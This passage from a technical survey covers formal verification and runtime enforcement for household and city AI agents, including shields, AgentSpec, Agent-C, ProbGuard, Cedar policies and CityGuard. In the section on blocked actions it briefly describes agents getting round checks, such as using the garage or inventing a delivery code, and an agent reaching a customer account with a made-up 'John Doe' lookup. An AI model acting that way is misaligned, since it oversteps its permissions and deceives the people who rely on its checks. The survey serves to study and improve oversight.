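| Surroundings | One resident with six options, and a doorbell that never rings | Any sensor can change at any time |
| Priorities and interruptions | Left out | Included |
| States | 652,573 to 746,497 | 130,593 |
| Time per property | 20 to 31 seconds | 6 to 12 seconds |
| Result | Four properties proved | Three proved, four refuted |

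The second model allows more to happen but is smaller, because it leaves out short delays and the extra machinery of Brahms. It divides the hour before the robot suggests television into 15-minute steps.

One refuted property was that if the fridge door is open and the robot hasn't yet alerted the resident, it will eventually go to the living room and say so. The fridge alert has priority 60 and answering the doorbell has priority 70, so the robot may answer the doorbell instead. In the model, the bell can ring again whenever the robot is free, so the alert may never happen. Dixon and colleagues could prove only that the robot finishes the alert once it has selected it, because that behaviour can't be interrupted. Going to the kitchen has priority 40 and can be interrupted, so the robot may not arrive even after setting off.

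None of the four properties that Webster and colleagues had proved could be proved in the new model. Both sets of results are correct for their models, which used the same rules for the robot but differed in what else they included. The first model covered only a house where one thing happens at a time, so a supplier who advertised its proofs would have been promising that the robot obeys instructions under that condition.

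The four refutations don't necessarily mean that the robot is badly designed, since a doorbell that rings forever isn't realistic. Dixon and colleagues had predicted all seven results from the priorities, so the exercise confirmed their understanding of the rules. The refutations do show a designer which assumptions are missing. If the doorbell and other urgent events are assumed to eventually leave the robot enough time, and the fridge door to stay open, a proof that the alert happens may succeed. It wouldn't show that anyone hears the alert, because the second model contains no resident.

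The hand translation was slow and error-prone, and Gainer, Dixon and colleagues later automated the verification of the robot's rules in *CRutoN*. Other researchers have put people back into the model. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people dress, cites work that models service robots and humans as hybrid automata and uses statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of success from many simulated runs. This approach models people more realistically but does not check every possible run.

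The Robot House studies use a method typical of the field. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024, selected from 20,764 search results. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime verification and 18 used theorem proving, with some papers using more than one method. The papers usually described the robot with state machines and stated its requirements in temporal logic. Azaiez and colleagues warn that the counts may understate other methods because they searched for these three by name. The counts also cover only published research, so they don't show whether a method is used in products.

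### Several agents sharing a home or a street

When two agents depend on each other, an engineer can verify each one separately under stated assumptions about the other and then combine the results by logic. Fisher and colleagues did this for a team in which one robot finds a trapped person and another lifts the rubble. The combined proof also assumes that messages between the robots arrive.

This works if the same engineer knows both programs. But in a home, the car charger and the water heater may come from different makers, either of which may update its software at any time. It is then more useful to ask what one agent can guarantee whatever the other does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express this. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ means that the group of agents A has a strategy, a way of choosing its members' actions, that makes φ true no matter what the other agents do. MCMAS, a model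 checker developed at Imperial College London, can check such formulas. The user describes each agent's possible states, the actions it may take in each state, and how all the agents' actions together determine the next state.

Suppose a house has a power limit of 9 kW. The charger draws 7 kW and the water heater 3 kW, so running both overloads the supply. Every 15 minutes, each agent chooses to be on or off, and each needs 15 minutes to finish its job. In the formulas below, U means "until".

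| Question | Formula | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the two agents together finish both jobs without an overload? | ⟨⟨charger, heater⟩⟩ (¬overload U both_done) | Yes, by taking turns |
| Can the charger alone prevent overloads for ever? | ⟨⟨charger⟩⟩ G ¬overload | Yes, by never charging |
| Can the charger alone get the car charged without an overload? | ⟨⟨charger⟩⟩ (¬overload U car_charged) | No, because the heater may stay on |

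An ordinary model check of the two current programs might find no overload, but it would have to be repeated after every update. The ATL answers hold for any program either maker might install, as long as the device has the same options. They also show what agreement the house needs. If the heater must stay off in every other quarter-hour, the answer to the last question becomes yes, and if the charger stays off in the remaining quarter-hours, the heater has the same guarantee. Each maker then only has to prove that its own device stays off when required.

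Standard ATL assumes that every agent can observe the whole state of the system. Real devices often can't observe each other's state, so they can't follow a strategy that depends on it. Some versions of ATL allow for partial information, but checking a system against them is harder. If the agents can also remember everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system satisfies a given formula.

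On a street of homes, whether the agents' decisions are safe can depend on how many homes there are. Suppose a cable can supply two water heaters at once, and each heater's agent checks the cable and switches on if fewer than two are running. Two homes can never overload the cable, but with three, all the agents may check at the same moment, find the cable free and switch on together. A proof for two homes therefore doesn't cover three, and a city can't run a separate proof for every size of street.

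Parameterised verification aims to prove a property once for any number of identical agents. No algorithm can do this for every system, but some designs make it easy. In the street, the homes could pass around two electronic tokens, and a heater could run only while its agent held one. Agents can use a token or pass it on but cannot create one, so there are never more than two tokens, and at most two heaters run at once however many homes there are. For some other kinds of system, researchers can prove that there is a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more cannot introduce a new violation, and then check only the cases up to that number. Both approaches depend on the agents being identical. If one old heater resends a token when a message seems lost, it could put a third token into circulation.

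### Learned controllers

BDI verification and MCMAS both need a human-readable description of the agent's states and choices. A heating controller trained by trial and error may be a neural network, which turns numbers such as temperature and time of day into a power setting and contains no statement that could count as a belief. Azaiez and colleagues found that 31 of their 181 papers applied formal methods to at least one learned component of this general kind. The number of such papers per year has risen since 2018 but was still no more than six in 2024.

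A verifier can still ask whether a network's output is acceptable for every input in some range. Take a tiny network that sets a heater's power p, in kilowatts, from the room temperature T. It has two internal units, each of which outputs zero until T passes a threshold:

h₁ = max(0, T − 18)  
h₂ = max(0, T − 22)  
p = 3 − 0.75h₁ + 0.75h₂

The heater must be off at every temperature between 22 and 35°C. A quick way to check this is to work out the range of each unit separately. Over these temperatures, h₁ lies between 4 and 17 and h₂ between 0 and 13, so p could be anything from −9.75 to 9.75. This method can't rule out that the heater is on, because it allows h₁ to be at its lowest while h₂ is at its highest. That never happens, since both depend on the same temperature.

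An exact method considers which units are active. Above 22°C both are, so p = 3 − 0.75(T − 18) + 0.75(T − 22), which is zero throughout that range, and the requirement holds. Exact methods become slow as networks grow because each unit may be active or inactive, and a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Practical tools use quick bounds to discard most combinations and split into cases only where they have to.

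Such tools can handle controllers with hundreds or thousands of units. By 2025 they had also been used on image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, but only to prove that small changes to a particular picture wouldn't change the answer. The largest openly available LLMs have about a trillion parameters, several thousand times as many. A faster verifier would not be enough to verify them, because nobody knows how to define the set of all sentences that amount to a request to unlock the door, whereas a heating requirement can be stated in terms of temperatures and power.

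For a small controller there is also the option of replacing the network with something easier to check. An engineer runs the trained network in a large number of situations, records its choices, and fits a decision tree to them. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a setting, for example:

- If the room is below 17.5°C, turn the heating on.
- Otherwise, if nobody is home, turn it off.
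- Otherwise, turn it on below 20°C and off at 20°C or above.

Suppose the heating must be on whenever somebody is home and the room is below 18°C. The decision tree turns the heating off only when the house is empty or the room is at least 20°C. Neither condition can hold when the requirement applies, so the tree satisfies it. If the check had failed, the engineer could have corrected the setting directly, which is hard to do in a neural network.

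The proof applies to the tree, so the supplier has to install the tree in place of the network. The tree only approximates the network, and it may waste energy in situations where the network had learned something subtler. This is usually acceptable for heating, because there are few inputs and the sensible rules are simple. The method would not work for an agent that responds to open-ended requests in English.

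### When the agent is an LLM

An LLM agent can report a belief, for instance by writing "the fridge door seems to be open" before it acts, but its next action may not depend on that sentence. A BDI agent selects a plan because a stored belief matches the plan's condition, so a verifier can change the belief and see exactly which choices change. In an LLM, whatever corresponds to a belief is spread across a vast number of values that nobody can reliably interpret, so the formula G(B fridge_open → F I alert_resident) has nothing definite to refer to. Fisher and colleagues had already excluded opaque systems such as neural networks from their method for this reason.

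Some researchers have responded by checking the LLM's output rather than how it was produced. The agent writes a plan before acting, and a program converts the plan into a state machine in which each action moves the home from one state to the next. A model checker then tests the state machine against temporal-logic requirements. Suppose a resident asks the agent to get the house ready for the night, and it plans to lock the doors, switch off the hall light, and unlock the door when the resident's daughter comes home late. The last step violates a requirement that the hall light be on whenever the door is unlocked at night. The agent can then revise the plan, as with a rejected routine. A plan without branches has only one path to check, but if it has conditions or loops, the model checker must search through the different paths it could take.

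The weak point is translation, because a plan in ordinary English must be converted into states and actions, often by another LLM. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems, had the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, the model checker gives a correct answer about a different plan. Evidence that plan checking works in homes is also thin. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, Dantas and colleagues rated 12 as being at high risk of bias, including one on verifying LLM plans for physical tasks, and only six as low risk.

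A home platform can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the agent to write its plan as a list of device commands, which needs hardly any translation, like a stored routine. If something unexpected makes the agent change its plan, the new plan still needs a check before the agent continues.

Another option is to let a verified BDI agent make the decisions and use the LLM only to propose plans. The BDI agent takes its beliefs from the sensors, asks the LLM for possible plans in a fixed vocabulary of actions, and adopts one only if its own rules allow it. Verification treats the LLM as another source of unpredictable input. The model checker explores every proposal that the vocabulary permits, up to some maximum length, so a successful proof holds whatever the LLM proposes. Unlike a proof about the LLM itself, it would still hold if the LLM were replaced with a newer one.

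Fisher and Dennis worked out a version of this design before LLM agents existed. In their example, a pilotless aircraft has failed and must crash somewhere, and a planner supplies options for which the programmer wrote no plan. The agent ranks harm to humans above harm to animals, and harm to animals above damage to property. Verification must show that the agent chooses an option that violates some concern only if every other available option violates one at least as serious. A home agent could treat an LLM's suggestions for dealing with a smoke alarm in the same way.

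This property compares only the options on offer. If all the LLM's suggestions are dangerous, the agent can pick the least dangerous one and still satisfy the property, so the programmer should add a safe default such as sounding the alarm and calling for help. The agent also has to know which concerns each option violates. If the LLM supplies that information, the proof depends on the LLM being right. If it comes from a table of each action's dangers, someone has to write the table, and the agent can't use actions that aren't in it.

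That restriction matters little in a home with a few dozen devices and a known list of commands, but it matters more in a care service, where an LLM is useful largely because it can handle requests that nobody foresaw. A supplier who wants that flexibility may prefer to let the LLM decide and to concentrate its own effort on a separate program that blocks unsafe commands.

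## Leaving the agent unverified and checking each action

A program that blocks unsafe commands can be very small. A check on a door lock might take ten lines of code and read four or five facts about the home, while the LLM sending the commands has billions of parameters. An engineer can prove that the check will block every dangerous command, even though nobody can prove that the LLM will never send one. If every command has to pass the check, the proof holds however the agent reasons and whichever company supplies it.

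The hub in the kitchen example worked this way, and the proof did not depend on who sent the commands. The general argument is by induction. Suppose the home starts in a safe state, and the check allows only commands that lead from one safe state to another. The home is then safe after the first command, therefore after the second, and so on. The engineer only has to prove that each allowed command keeps the home safe, so the proof stays short even if the agent acts thousands of times a day.

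The argument fails if the agent can control the lock another way, such as through the lock maker's own app, or if it can edit the rules. It also fails if the home can become unsafe without a command, such as when someone turns on the oven by its knob.

### From proposed command to decision

Suppose a resident tells her assistant to "unlock the door for the courier" and goes back to a video call. Runtime enforcement then works as follows:

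1. The LLM proposes a call, such as `unlock(front_door, 60 seconds)`. The software around the LLM holds the call instead of sending it to the lock.
2. The check reads the call and the state of the home, for example whether the alarm is on and whether the courier has typed the right delivery code into the keypad.
3. A rule turns these facts into a decision.
4. If the rule allows the call, the hub sends it to the lock. Otherwise the hub refuses it and tells the agent why, asks the resident, or runs a different command, such as opening a parcel box.

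The check should take its facts from the devices, not from the agent. For example, an LLM may act as if the courier has given the code because that was written in a note on the parcel.

This kind of check can enforce safety properties by blocking any step that would break one, but it can't enforce the liveness property that the courier eventually gets in. Blocking a command doesn't make the agent propose a better one.

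### Shields computed from a model

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, were building such checks before LLM agents existed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes one called a shield, which is computed from a safety property and a simplified model of the program's surroundings. The shield either gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

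A shield checks the consequences of an action beyond the next step. Suppose an agent fills a bath in which the water must never rise above 40 cm. Once the valve opens, it stays open for two minutes, and each minute adds 3 or 4 cm. A simple rule against opening the valve at 40 cm or more would still allow the agent to open it at 37 cm, making a violation unavoidable.

The computer calculates the shield by working backwards from the violation. With one minute left before the valve closes, a level above 36 cm may rise above 40 cm. Opening the valve when the level is above 32 cm may bring it above 36 cm a minute later, so the shield blocks that action. Below 32 cm, the agent can take any action, and a safe action will always be available afterwards.

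This guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the water pressure rises and the tap adds 5 cm a minute, the shield will allow the bath to overflow. Recent systems for LLM agents mostly rely less on such a model, and they differ in what information their rules can use.

### Rules about the next command

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules that a person can read. A rule for the courier could look like this:

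```
rule @courier
trigger unlock
check !delivery_code_confirmed
enforce user_inspection
end
```

AgentSpec evaluates the rule's "check" condition before any unlock command. If nobody has confirmed a delivery code, it pauses the agent and asks the resident. A rule can also stop the task, run a preset action, or tell the LLM to reconsider, although that leaves the decision with the LLM. AgentSpec allows any command that no rule covers, so an agent that can't unlock the front door may still be able to open the garage.

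Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on simulated household tasks, some of them dangerous, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. With AgentSpec's rules in place, the share of dangerous tasks the agent carried out fell from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. The share of harmless tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took about a millisecond, compared with almost ten seconds for an average task. AgentSpec also kept a simulated self-driving car within the law in all eight traffic scenarios tested.

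The zeros are less surprising given that the researchers wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the benchmark's risks. A dozen short rules can express these hazards, but the results don't show that a household or supplier would have thought of them in advance. When an LLM wrote the rules, one of them banned all pouring, including onto houseplants.

AgentSpec also lacks the proof that makes this approach attractive. Wang and colleagues define mathematically what a rule means but report no proof that their program follows the definition. Each condition is a separate piece of Python code, and a mistake in `delivery_code_confirmed` could let a stranger in.

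### Rules about what happened earlier

Whether the agent may unlock the door can depend on the order of events. Suppose a courier rings at 10:02, types the right code at 10:03 and comes in at 10:04. At 10:20 somebody else rings. A check that only asks whether anyone has confirmed a code today would let this person in as well. The rule should be that the confirmation came after the most recent ring. With S for "since", temporal logic expresses it as

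G(unlock → (¬ring S confirmed))

or "whenever the door unlocks, nobody has rung since the last confirmation". At 10:04 the condition holds. At 10:21 it doesn't, because of the ring at 10:20.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules of this type. It translates them into logical constraints, and at each step an SMT solver checks whether the agent's next call is compatible with them, given what has already happened. If the call isn't compatible, Agent-C makes the LLM produce another one. It can intervene while an openly available model is still writing the call, but with a closed model it has to wait for the whole call before checking it.

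The tests used retail and airline customer service. Without any check, closed frontier models followed the rules 80.56% of the time on average, and with Agent-C they always did. Dantas and colleagues add that GPT-5's score for completed tasks also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because Agent-C replaces a forbidden call instead of only refusing it. They list its runtime overhead as unquantified. Perfect compliance is expected from a system that blocks every rule-breaking call, so the increase in completed tasks is the more informative result.

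### Proving a check that an LLM wrote

*VeriGuard* (2025), from Google, lets an LLM write the check itself and then proves that the code is correct before anyone uses it. For the courier, the specification might say that whenever the check allows an unlocking, somebody has confirmed the code and the alarm is off. Suppose the LLM writes:

```
def allow_unlock(confirmed, expected, alarm_on):
    return (confirmed or expected) and not alarm_on
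```

The proof fails because the function also allows unlocking when a delivery is expected but nobody has confirmed a code. A tester might not try that combination, but a verifier covers every combination. The LLM can then correct the line. Once the proof succeeds, the function checks every proposed action while the agent runs.

Of the designs for LLM agents described so far, VeriGuard comes closest to the small, proved program that the approach is meant to provide. Dantas and colleagues point out that its policy has to be finite and fixed in advance. They also provide little evidence about how well VeriGuard works. They leave it out of their comparison of running costs, and none of the nine main claims whose evidence they grade depends on it.

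### Predicting a violation before it happens

Some violations develop gradually. Suppose a household decides that the door must never stay unlocked for more than five minutes. A rule that reacts at the five-minute mark would act too late, and one that reacts as soon as the door is unlocked would interrupt every delivery.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) uses the agent's past behaviour to estimate how likely a violation is. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts and counts how often the agent moved from one combination of these facts to another in recorded runs. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

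In a hypothetical set of 100 recorded deliveries, the agent locked the door straight after the courier left in 90. In the other ten it started another task with the door unlocked, and in five of those it came back in time to lock it. While the courier is at the door, the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Once the agent has started another task, it is 0.5. If the household sets the threshold at 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes only when the agent starts another task. ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every physically possible step, so that a step missing from the recordings doesn't get a probability of zero.

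Dantas and colleagues quote a 65.37% fall in unsafe behaviour by a household agent. The figure comes from ProbGuard, in which Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on simulated household tasks. They tried two responses to a predicted violation, stopping the task and adding a warning to the LLM's prompt.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
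|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With warnings, the share of unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%, a relative reduction of 65.37%, so about one run in seven was still unsafe. The agent completed the task in 47.74% of runs. The 80.4% completion rate that Dantas and colleagues give is relative to the agent's rate without a monitor. In at least 38% of runs, the agent neither acted unsafely nor finished the task.

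Looking up a stored probability took less than 50 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the LLM's own thinking time. (Dantas and colleagues wrongly list this cost as unreported.)

None of this is a guarantee. The warning is only text, and the LLM can ignore it. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun have a theorem about how close the estimated probabilities are to the true ones, but it requires at least 185 recorded runs to get within 0.1 with 95% confidence for the simplest kind of property. They used 30 per task, and they acknowledge the shortfall and present the results as a practical test. The theorem also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past.

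False alarms are another drawback. In tests on simulated cars, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but it also raised an alarm on every safe journey. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and its warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead.

### Amazon's Cedar policies

Runtime enforcement has also become a commercial product. On 3 March 2026, Amazon made a feature called Policy generally available in AgentCore, its cloud platform for running agents. Agents on the platform can reach outside tools through a gateway, and Policy checks each call at the gateway against rules in Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon created for deciding who may do what. It is a product for businesses, but a supplier of home services could put door locks behind the gateway like any other tool. The courier rules might be:

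```
permit (principal == Agent::"home",
        action == Action::"unlock",
        resource == Door::"front")
when { context.code_confirmed };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"unlock", resource)
when { context.alarm_on };
```

Cedar allows a call only if at least one "permit" rule applies to it and no "forbid" rule does. It also refuses the garage door call, because no rule permits it. AgentSpec instead allows whatever its rules don't mention. Refusing by default protects against dangers the rule writers forgot, but it also blocks harmless requests that nobody foresaw.

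Because Cedar rules have no loops, a program can translate them into logical constraints and analyse them for all possible requests at once. An SMT solver can then check, for example, whether the door could ever unlock without a confirmed code, or whether a new version of the rules allows anything the old one refused. If it finds that either can happen, it produces a specific case. Amazon uses this kind of analysis to warn customers about rules that allow too much, refuse too much or can never apply.

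Amazon's engineers have written a mathematical model of Cedar in Lean, a theorem prover, and used it to prove several statements:

- Cedar refuses every request that no rule permits.
- A "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- If Cedar's validator accepts a rule, the rule cannot fail because of a missing fact or a value of the wrong type, although a few other errors, such as arithmetic overflow, remain possible.
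- The translation into constraints for the solver preserves the meaning of the rules.

The result about the validator matters because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error and decides using the others. If the alarm's status were missing from a request, an unvalidated "forbid" rule that checks it would fail and the door could unlock.

The proofs are about the Lean model, while customers run a program written in Rust. Amazon compares the program with the model on large numbers of random inputs, but this testing doesn't prove that the two always agree. The proofs also don't cover the gateway, the truth of facts such as `code_confirmed`, or the LLM that can turn a customer's plain English into Cedar rules. Cedar keeps no history, so to enforce the rule about the second visitor, something else has to record the rings and confirmations and pass the result to Cedar.

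Anyone can download the Lean proofs and recheck them by computer, so nobody has to trust the company on these points. The proofs can't confirm the company's claim that the whole product keeps agents within bounds, because that depends on how customers connect their tools and write their rules. None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed tests this claim.

### Blocked actions and finished tasks

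Blocking an unsafe action doesn't complete the user's task. An agent that can't open the door without a code may give up, and the parcel goes back to the depot. A household that keeps missing deliveries may eventually switch the check off. The agent may instead look for a way in that the rules don't cover, such as using the garage or inventing a delivery code. Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each permitted. The number of blocked actions may therefore be a poor measure of whether the service is safe to use.

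Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, provide the main evidence for the objection. They argue that the right measure is the safe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule along the way. For n tasks, with rᵢ = 1 if task i succeeds and vᵢ = 1 if the agent breaks a rule during it (and 0 otherwise), the rate is

SSR = (1/n) Σ rᵢ(1 − vᵢ)

In a hypothetical set of 100 deliveries, the parcel ends up indoors in 60, but in 40 of those 60 the agent opened the door without a confirmed code. The ordinary success rate is therefore 60% and the safe success rate is 20%. A perfect check would block every unconfirmed unlocking. If the agent responded by asking for the code and then admitting the courier in four of the 40 unsafe cases, but gave up in the other 36, only 24 of the 100 parcels would get in.

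A block can lower the safe success rate only if it is mistaken, because a correct block interrupts a task that would have counted as unsafe anyway. For example, if the keypad failed in ten of the deliveries that used to go well, the rate would fall from 24% to 14%.

Sah and colleagues tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs of simulated airline and retail customer service. In their best-known result, a check blocked 94.1% of the actions that broke a rule, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely. The table compares agents without a check to agents with a check that included the company's rules.

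| Model and tasks | Completed, no check | Completed safely, no check | Completed, with check | Completed safely, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In these figures, the safe success rate stayed the same or rose slightly when the check was enforced, so the check didn't cause the low rates. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless summarise the study as showing that enforcement reduces the safe success rate. The study does show that blocking most of the forbidden actions didn't make these agents safe and useful.

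The 94.1% also applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. With the check, the agent still completed 20.9% of those tasks unsafely, barely below the 21.2% without it. Nearly all its violations on these tasks involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a check, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The check was an LLM, not a proved program, and it was incomplete. It had instructions to approve every customer lookup, so it would probably have allowed this one.

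Using an LLM as the check also took a lot of computation. Together with an added planning step, it multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8.

The household studies provide better evidence that enforcement reduces task completion. AgentSpec's rules lowered the completion rate on harmless tasks by about four percentage points. ProbGuard's warnings lowered completion by about 12 points, and at its strictest setting the agent completed only one task in ten.

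### What defenders of runtime checks propose

One response is to check the whole plan before the agent starts, as with the plan for getting the house ready for the night. In the courier case, the check could reveal that the plan never asks for a code, in time to add that step. Checking the whole plan also catches harmful combinations of individually permitted actions.

Another is to help the agent find a permitted way to finish. In one of the airline runs, the check blocked a booking change because the agent hadn't verified the customer. The check returned that reason, and the agent asked for identification and completed the task safely. Such recoveries were rare with these models, and more attempts wouldn't have helped much. Of the 28 runs in which the check blocked the agent three times in a row, only one succeeded.

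Agent-C suggests that better models and better-designed checks can do much more. Its measure of usefulness counts tasks that the agent completes while following the rules, which is very close to the safe success rate. GPT-5 scored 70.6% on this measure, also on retail and airline customer service tasks. The two studies used different models, rules and checks, so they don't show which of these made the difference, but they do show that enforcement doesn't inevitably push the rate below 5%. But Agent-C replaces only one call at a time, and Dantas and colleagues found no system that produces a new stretch of a plan and guarantees that it follows the rules.

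Dantas and colleagues also suggest that agents cope badly with refusals because they rarely encounter them in training. A known result about learning from examples is that an agent with a small error rate ε in familiar situations may make on the order of T²ε mistakes over T steps if each mistake leads it into less familiar situations, compared with Tε if mistakes don't build on each other. If this explains the failures, training agents on refused actions should help, but nobody has tested this directly.

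The last proposal is a safe fallback for when the agent is stuck. For the courier, the hub could open a parcel box or call the resident. This may not complete the task as requested, but it limits the harm from a refusal. Doing nothing is often a good fallback for a door lock, although a check that keeps the door locked during a fire could trap someone. It is a bad fallback for a stove that is already on. Where inaction is dangerous, the check has to be able to act by itself, and someone has to verify those actions too.

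### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims in this field on a four-level scale from medicine: high, moderate, low and very low. Each claim started at high and lost a level for each kind of weakness, such as flawed studies, conflicting results, tests in a narrow or artificial setting, or too little data. Seven of the nine ended at very low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

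The seven weakly supported claims include that rules in temporal logic can achieve 100% compliance, that ProbGuard warns of violations without false alarms, and that enforcement lowers the safe success rate. The case for runtime enforcement and the main objection to it therefore rest on equally weak evidence. The two claims rated moderate are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that LLMs usually produce grammatically correct temporal-logic formulas, neither of which is about whether enforcement works.

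The grading is lenient in one respect, because studies that aren't randomised trials usually start at low. A repeat of the search in September 2026 found ten eligible papers that the review had missed, including papers on two more systems for checking agents' actions. The review found no independent replication of the 94% result, and both household studies, of AgentSpec and ProbGuard, used simulated homes.

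## Monitoring city services against written requirements

A check on one agent's commands can miss harm that several agents cause together. This is a particular problem in cities, where different departments and companies supply the services that run traffic signals, street closures and pollution controls. One supplier can formally verify the control software for a whole metro line, but nobody has the code for every service in a city. *CityGuard* (Ma, Preum and Stankovic, 2017) therefore proposed checking the joint effect of the services against the city's requirements, such as its limits on noise and air pollution.

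In one example, a traffic service relieves a congested highway by sending vehicles along a road near homes, while keeping carbon monoxide from their exhaust within the safe limit. A nearby chemical factory also keeps its emissions within the limit. Suppose the limit is 9 parts per million, the traffic adds 5 and the factory adds 6. Each could have a valid proof that it respects the limit, even though together they expose residents to 11 parts per million.

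Ma and colleagues call this an environmental conflict. Services can also have device conflicts, in which they send incompatible commands to the same equipment. For example, a pedestrian service may request a green signal while a congestion service requests a red one.

### Simulating requests before granting them

CityGuard is a program that runs between the services and the city's equipment. It intercepts each request, which states the device, the action and how long the action should last, and then works as follows:

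1. It simulates each request alone, starting from the current state of the city, and rejects any that would violate a requirement.
2. It looks for requests that contradict each other, or an action already under way, on the same device.
3. It simulates the remaining requests together to find joint effects such as the carbon monoxide.
4. If there is a conflict, it favours the service with the higher priority. A city might rank safety first, then emergencies, the environment and traffic.

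The predictions come from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Added models convert the number and speed of vehicles into noise and emissions. CityGuard is a form of runtime enforcement, like the shield for the bath. But the shield allowed for every rate at which the water might rise, while CityGuard checks only the futures it simulates and assumes that people follow the services' instructions. Ma and colleagues say it improves safety but does not guarantee it.

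CityGuard was tested on a simulated half of Manhattan with 454 traffic lights and ten kinds of service. The services often conflicted. In one simulated hour, the congestion service took 42,048 actions, 20,313 of which conflicted with the pedestrian service. The accident service, which closes streets around a crash, raised the average wait of emergency vehicles from 9.5 to 19.3 seconds, and CityGuard brought it back to 9.6. CityGuard also prevented all 20 collisions that the services caused when tested one at a time, although this count includes any vehicle that got too close to the one in front. The same simulator, SUMO, modeled the city and made CityGuard's predictions, so the tests couldn't show how CityGuard performs when its predictions are wrong.

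### Choosing which requirement to break

A fixed priority order can reject more requests than necessary. In *CityResolver*, Ma, Stankovic and Feng describe a system that looks for better compromises. In their example, a traffic service wants seven signals on 1st Avenue to stay green for five minutes. An emergency service wants three signals green on East 4th Street, which crosses the avenue, so that a patient can reach hospital.

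CityResolver gives each request i a weight wᵢ for its priority and a variable μᵢ, which is 1 if the city accepts the request and 0 if it doesn't. It then maximises

Σ wᵢμᵢ

subject to constraints. If requests 3 and 10 contradict each other, μ₃ + μ₁₀ ≤ 1. If requests 9 and 10 make sense only together, μ₉ = μ₁₀. With a weight of 2 for emergency requests and 1 for traffic requests, refusing only the traffic signal at the crossing scores 6 + 6 = 12. Keeping that signal and refusing the two linked emergency requests scores 7 + 2 = 9.

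CityResolver simulates a few of these options and shows an official how long each would violate each requirement. In the example, the option that favours the ambulance violates the limits on school noise and traffic delays. The option that favours traffic meets both limits but makes emergency vehicles wait longer than ten seconds most of the time. The official can choose between them or set a rule in advance, such as always putting the ambulance limit first.

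Ma and colleagues compared the number of violated requirements in five simulated conflicts:

| Services in conflict | No control | CityGuard | CityResolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, emergency | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Traffic, emergency, accident | 28 | 18 | 2 |
| Traffic, parking, events | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Two air-pollution services, noise, events | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Emergency, accident, infrastructure, pedestrian, noise | 39 | 32 | 4 |

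With CityResolver's compromise between traffic and emergency services, emergency vehicles waited 9.8 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds with CityGuard, but carbon monoxide emissions were about 40% lower.

### Writing a noise limit as a formula

CityResolver states its requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which compares measured quantities with numbers over stated periods. For example, G[0,30] (noise < 50) means that noise stays below 50 decibels (dB) for the next 30 minutes. STL also gives a margin, which here is the smallest value of 50 − noise during the period. If the readings are 42, 47 and 49 dB, the margin is 1 dB, so measurement errors smaller than that can't change whether the requirement is met.

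City regulations usually concern many places at once. Ma, Stankovic and Feng (2021), in *Toward Formal Methods for Smart Cities*, give the example of a rule that average noise within one mile of schools should be below 50 dB. STL has no way to average over places, so Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities*, extended it to a language called SaSTL. One new operator combines readings from an area into an average, sum, maximum or minimum. The other counts the places where a formula holds, or gives their share of the total. In slightly simplified notation, the school rule for the next two hours is

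everywhere(School) G[0,2] (avg[0,1] noise < 50)

where [0,2] is in hours and [0,1] in miles. Suppose there are two schools, each with three sensors within a mile:

| Time | Readings near school A | Average | Readings near school B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 44, 48, 55 | 49 | 46, 47, 48 | 47 |
| 10:00 | 45, 47, 52 | 48 | 47, 49, 57 | 51 |
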